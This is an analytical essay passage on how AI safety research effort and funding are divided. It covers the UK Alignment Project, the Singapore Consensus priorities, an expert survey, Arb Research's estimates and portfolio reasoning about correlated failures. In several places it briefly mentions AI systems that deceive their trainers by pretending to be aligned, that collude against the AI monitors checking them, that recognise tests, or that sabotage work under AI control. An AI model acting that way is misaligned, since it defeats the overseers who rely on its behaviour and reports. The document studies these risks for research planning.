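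The UK's Alignment Project spreads its money more thinly. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) reported just over £15 million in funding at launch. The fund later grew to more than £27 million, a fifth of it from OpenAI. The institute gave individual projects between £50,000 and £1 million, averaging about £450,000. Applications came from 42 countries, and the successful projects are in eight.

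The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two goals, either of which applicants could work on. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and the other is to design systems that don't try. These correspond closely to Google DeepMind's two defences. The institute lists its research areas roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, not by importance. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese defended this breadth, arguing that the hardest problems need independent teams who test different assumptions.

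Singapore's government has tried to find priorities that rival countries and companies can share. It brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries in May 2026, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, wrote up the result after several rounds of comments. The document has no budget attached. It singles out three priorities:

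- Prevent misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, and prepare society to withstand it.
- Make *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and modify, safer.
- Find ways to test and control AI systems that recognise tests or undermine oversight.

The 2025 edition grouped research under assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. Casper and colleagues also believe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents by using existing methods, which supports the idea that adoption by laboratories is a bottleneck.

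Open-weight models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. This is a problem for Google DeepMind's misuse plan, which assumes that dangerous abilities will appear in models whose developers can control access. Restrictions on a leading model may therefore help for less than a year before people can download something similar. Shah and colleagues had already warned that attackers would switch to whichever developer had the weakest safeguards.

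A survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, comes closest to an explicit ranking. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew well from a list of 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated importance by how far they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). They rated tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's average ratings for importance and tractability.

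| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | People rating each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 and 4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 and 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 and 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 and 9 |
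| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 and 4 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 3 and 4 |
| Controlling access to models and securing their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 and 4 |

The exact order of the areas means little. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third. People also rated their own specialities, which may explain why 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area that was both important and tractable.

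The general preference for tests and monitoring over theory is better supported, because it appears across many areas. But it partly results from the survey's questions, since a programme that needs ten years scores badly when people judge it by what $10 million would achieve in two, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Resolution's grant is 16 times that amount and supports a long-term programme, so the survey provides little evidence against the grant. The lowest-ranked theoretical work also concerned traditional questions about machine learning, such as why very large networks can perform well on new data. Some of Resolution's work is close to these questions, but much of alignment theory is not.

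### Where people and money go

Arb Research's 2025 review of technical safety gives some idea of how people divide their time. By far the largest programme it describes is *iterative alignment*, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents do this "in some sense", mostly in teams at the big AI companies.

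That is at least 6 to 12 times as many people as Resolution, the best-funded new theory institute, hopes to employ within two years. The earlier estimate of 1,400 full-time AI safety workers may well have left out many people on the companies' training teams. If it included them, iterative alignment would account for more than a third of the total.

Money is even harder to divide up, because the companies do not publish what their safety teams cost. At an assumed $400,000 per person, 500 people would cost $200 million a year before computing, more than the $150 million that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team is known to have granted in 2025. This comparison shows only that the companies' own spending could easily exceed philanthropic funding.

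Arb Research's figures are rough for other reasons too. Its staff spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and mostly found work that had already led to papers or posts. They left out policy, security and most work on misuse, so the review cannot show whether the priorities agreed in Singapore receive enough money. It is also unclear how much of iterative alignment is safety work, because companies would do much of it even if they expected no catastrophe.

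Arb Research also lists the assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that progress is generally smooth and that models will not successfully deceive their trainers without practice. Iterative alignment, the largest programme, therefore shares Google DeepMind's assumption that there will be no sudden jumps. *AI control*, the attempt to get useful work from models that may be trying to sabotage it, is designed for a much worse case. Teams at Redwood Research, AISI and the three leading US laboratories work on it.

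Michael Dickens, who looked at policy work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, guessed that work to get safety measures adopted receives less than 10% as much money as research. Dickens also cites a count based on LinkedIn profiles that found three times as many governance researchers as governance advocates. These are quick estimates, and Dickens admits to not seriously trying to measure the balance between technical research and policy.

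### When to fund several things

If every extra dollar did as much good as the last, a funder who wanted to do the most good on average would put everything into the best project, even if they were unsure about timelines. A funder who gives equal weight to the broad and short views can average each project's two scores. Project A, the monitor, then scores 0.59 and Project B, the theory programme, scores 0.80, so all the money would go to theory.

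Diminishing returns justify splitting the money. Suppose the good done by each project rises with the square root of its share of the budget. On the broad view, the best split is 15% for the monitor and 85% for theory, which does 8.5% more good than funding only theory. On the short view, the best split is 66% for the monitor and 34% for theory, which does 23% more good than funding only the monitor. Splitting helps most when the projects' scores are close.

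This applies more to the field as a whole than to each donor. A donor too small to affect a project's returns should give everything to the project that others have most underfunded. Coefficient Giving provides so much of the money that it has to consider the overall balance itself.

Funding both projects also gives some protection at every date. If AI arrives in 2029, the monitor reduces risk by an average of 0.9 units and the theory programme by 0.12. In 2045 the figures are 0.1 and 1.92. The more even result is worth some sacrifice if protection at a given date also has diminishing returns, so that the first unit does more good than the second. This is the best argument for hedging between timelines.

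*Comparative advantage* is a reason for organisations to specialise while the field stays diverse. Suppose a laboratory can produce 10 units of monitoring or 5 of theory in a year, and an institute can produce 2 of monitoring or 4 of theory. The laboratory is better at both. If each divides its time equally, together they produce 6 units of monitoring and 4.5 of theory. If the institute does only theory and the laboratory spends 90% of its time on monitoring and the rest on theory, together they produce 9 units of monitoring and the same 4.5 of theory.

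Shah and colleagues, who set out Google DeepMind's position, think a company at the frontier should focus on methods that fit present systems, but they recommend that somebody also invest in agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods. A company can follow their plan without believing that the whole field should.

### Methods that fail together

Another reason to fund several methods is that one may work when another fails. Google DeepMind and the Singapore Consensus both rely on this idea, known as *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026), published in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, examines when it works. Suppose ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, and a catastrophe requires all ten to fail. The chance of catastrophe is one in ten billion if the failures are independent,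 but if the methods always fail together it is 10%, the same as with a single method.

The failures of real methods are partly correlated. Suppose two methods each fail 20% of the time, and half of those failures come from a shared cause that disables both. Using both reduces the chance of total failure from 20% to about 11%, and adding more methods with the same weakness could never bring it below 10%. Combining the first method with an unrelated one that fails 40% of the time reduces it to 8%. A funder could therefore do better by supporting the less reliable method.

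Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could defeat them:

- **Cost:** developers will not pay the *safety tax*, the expense or loss of performance that a method requires.
- **Jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves very suddenly.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people who use them to check one another.
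- **Narrow training:** training on one bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- **Judging:** evaluating work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but draws dangerous lessons from it.

| Method | Cost | Jumps | Deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
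| Human feedback | – | fails | fails | – | fails | fails | fails |
| AI feedback | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong training | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | – | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Changing internal representations | – | – | fails | – | – | – | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | – | unclear | – | – | – |
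| Iterated amplification | fails | – | – | – | – | – | fails |

Here "fails" means only that the condition creates a real chance of failure. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In *iterated amplification*, a person breaks a hard task into parts for AI systems to do, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

The three cheap training methods at the top of the table have almost the same weaknesses, so a company that used all three would gain much less protection than it would from three methods with different weaknesses. Debate and changing internal representations are a better pair, because at least one of them should still work under each condition except dangerous generalisation. That condition threatens every method except Scientist AI, and this strengthens the case for research on how models generalise, one of Resolution's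 main subjects.

These ratings are the two researchers' judgements and do not measure how likely any of the conditions is. They are also not always consistent with the accompanying text. The table lists no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, but according to the text it may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two and no longer looks much safer than the others. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and safety tests.

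When AI systems monitor other AI systems, collusion could defeat several layers of monitoring at once, so Shah and colleagues require any safety argument based on monitoring to account for it. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects would be better placed than private companies to develop Scientist AI or iterated amplification, because they expect companies to avoid methods with a high safety tax for fear of falling behind.

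### Whether the field bets too heavily on an early arrival

Toby Ord suspects that AI safety specialists already focus too much on the possibility of AI arriving early. Dickens, by contrast, argues that much current work would be most useful if transformative AI were more than 15 years away. According to Dickens, forecasts give a 25% to 75% chance that it arrives within 5 to 10 years.

The available figures are consistent with expecting advanced AI either soon or much later, because they do not record when anyone expects the work to be useful. More than 500 people work on improving the behaviour of present models, but their employers would want most of that work done whichever they expected, so the number is only weak evidence of what specialists believe. Research on present models can also be preparation for a late arrival if, as Dickens assumes, governments and companies take years to act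 on it. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for advanced AI within a few years, but its largest safety grant went to long-term theory.

Better data would settle only part of the question. Funders could ask every applicant when the work should be ready and which AI systems it would apply to, then add up the answers. Suppose they found that half of all effort was aimed at arrival around 2029. With logarithmic returns, the share of effort for each date should be proportional to its probability times its leverage. If leverage is equal at all three dates in the running example, someone with the broad view should want 30% of effort aimed at 2029 and would agree with Ord. With the leverage weights of 3, 1 and 1/3 used earlier, the same person should want 64% and would think the field was preparing too little for an early arrival.
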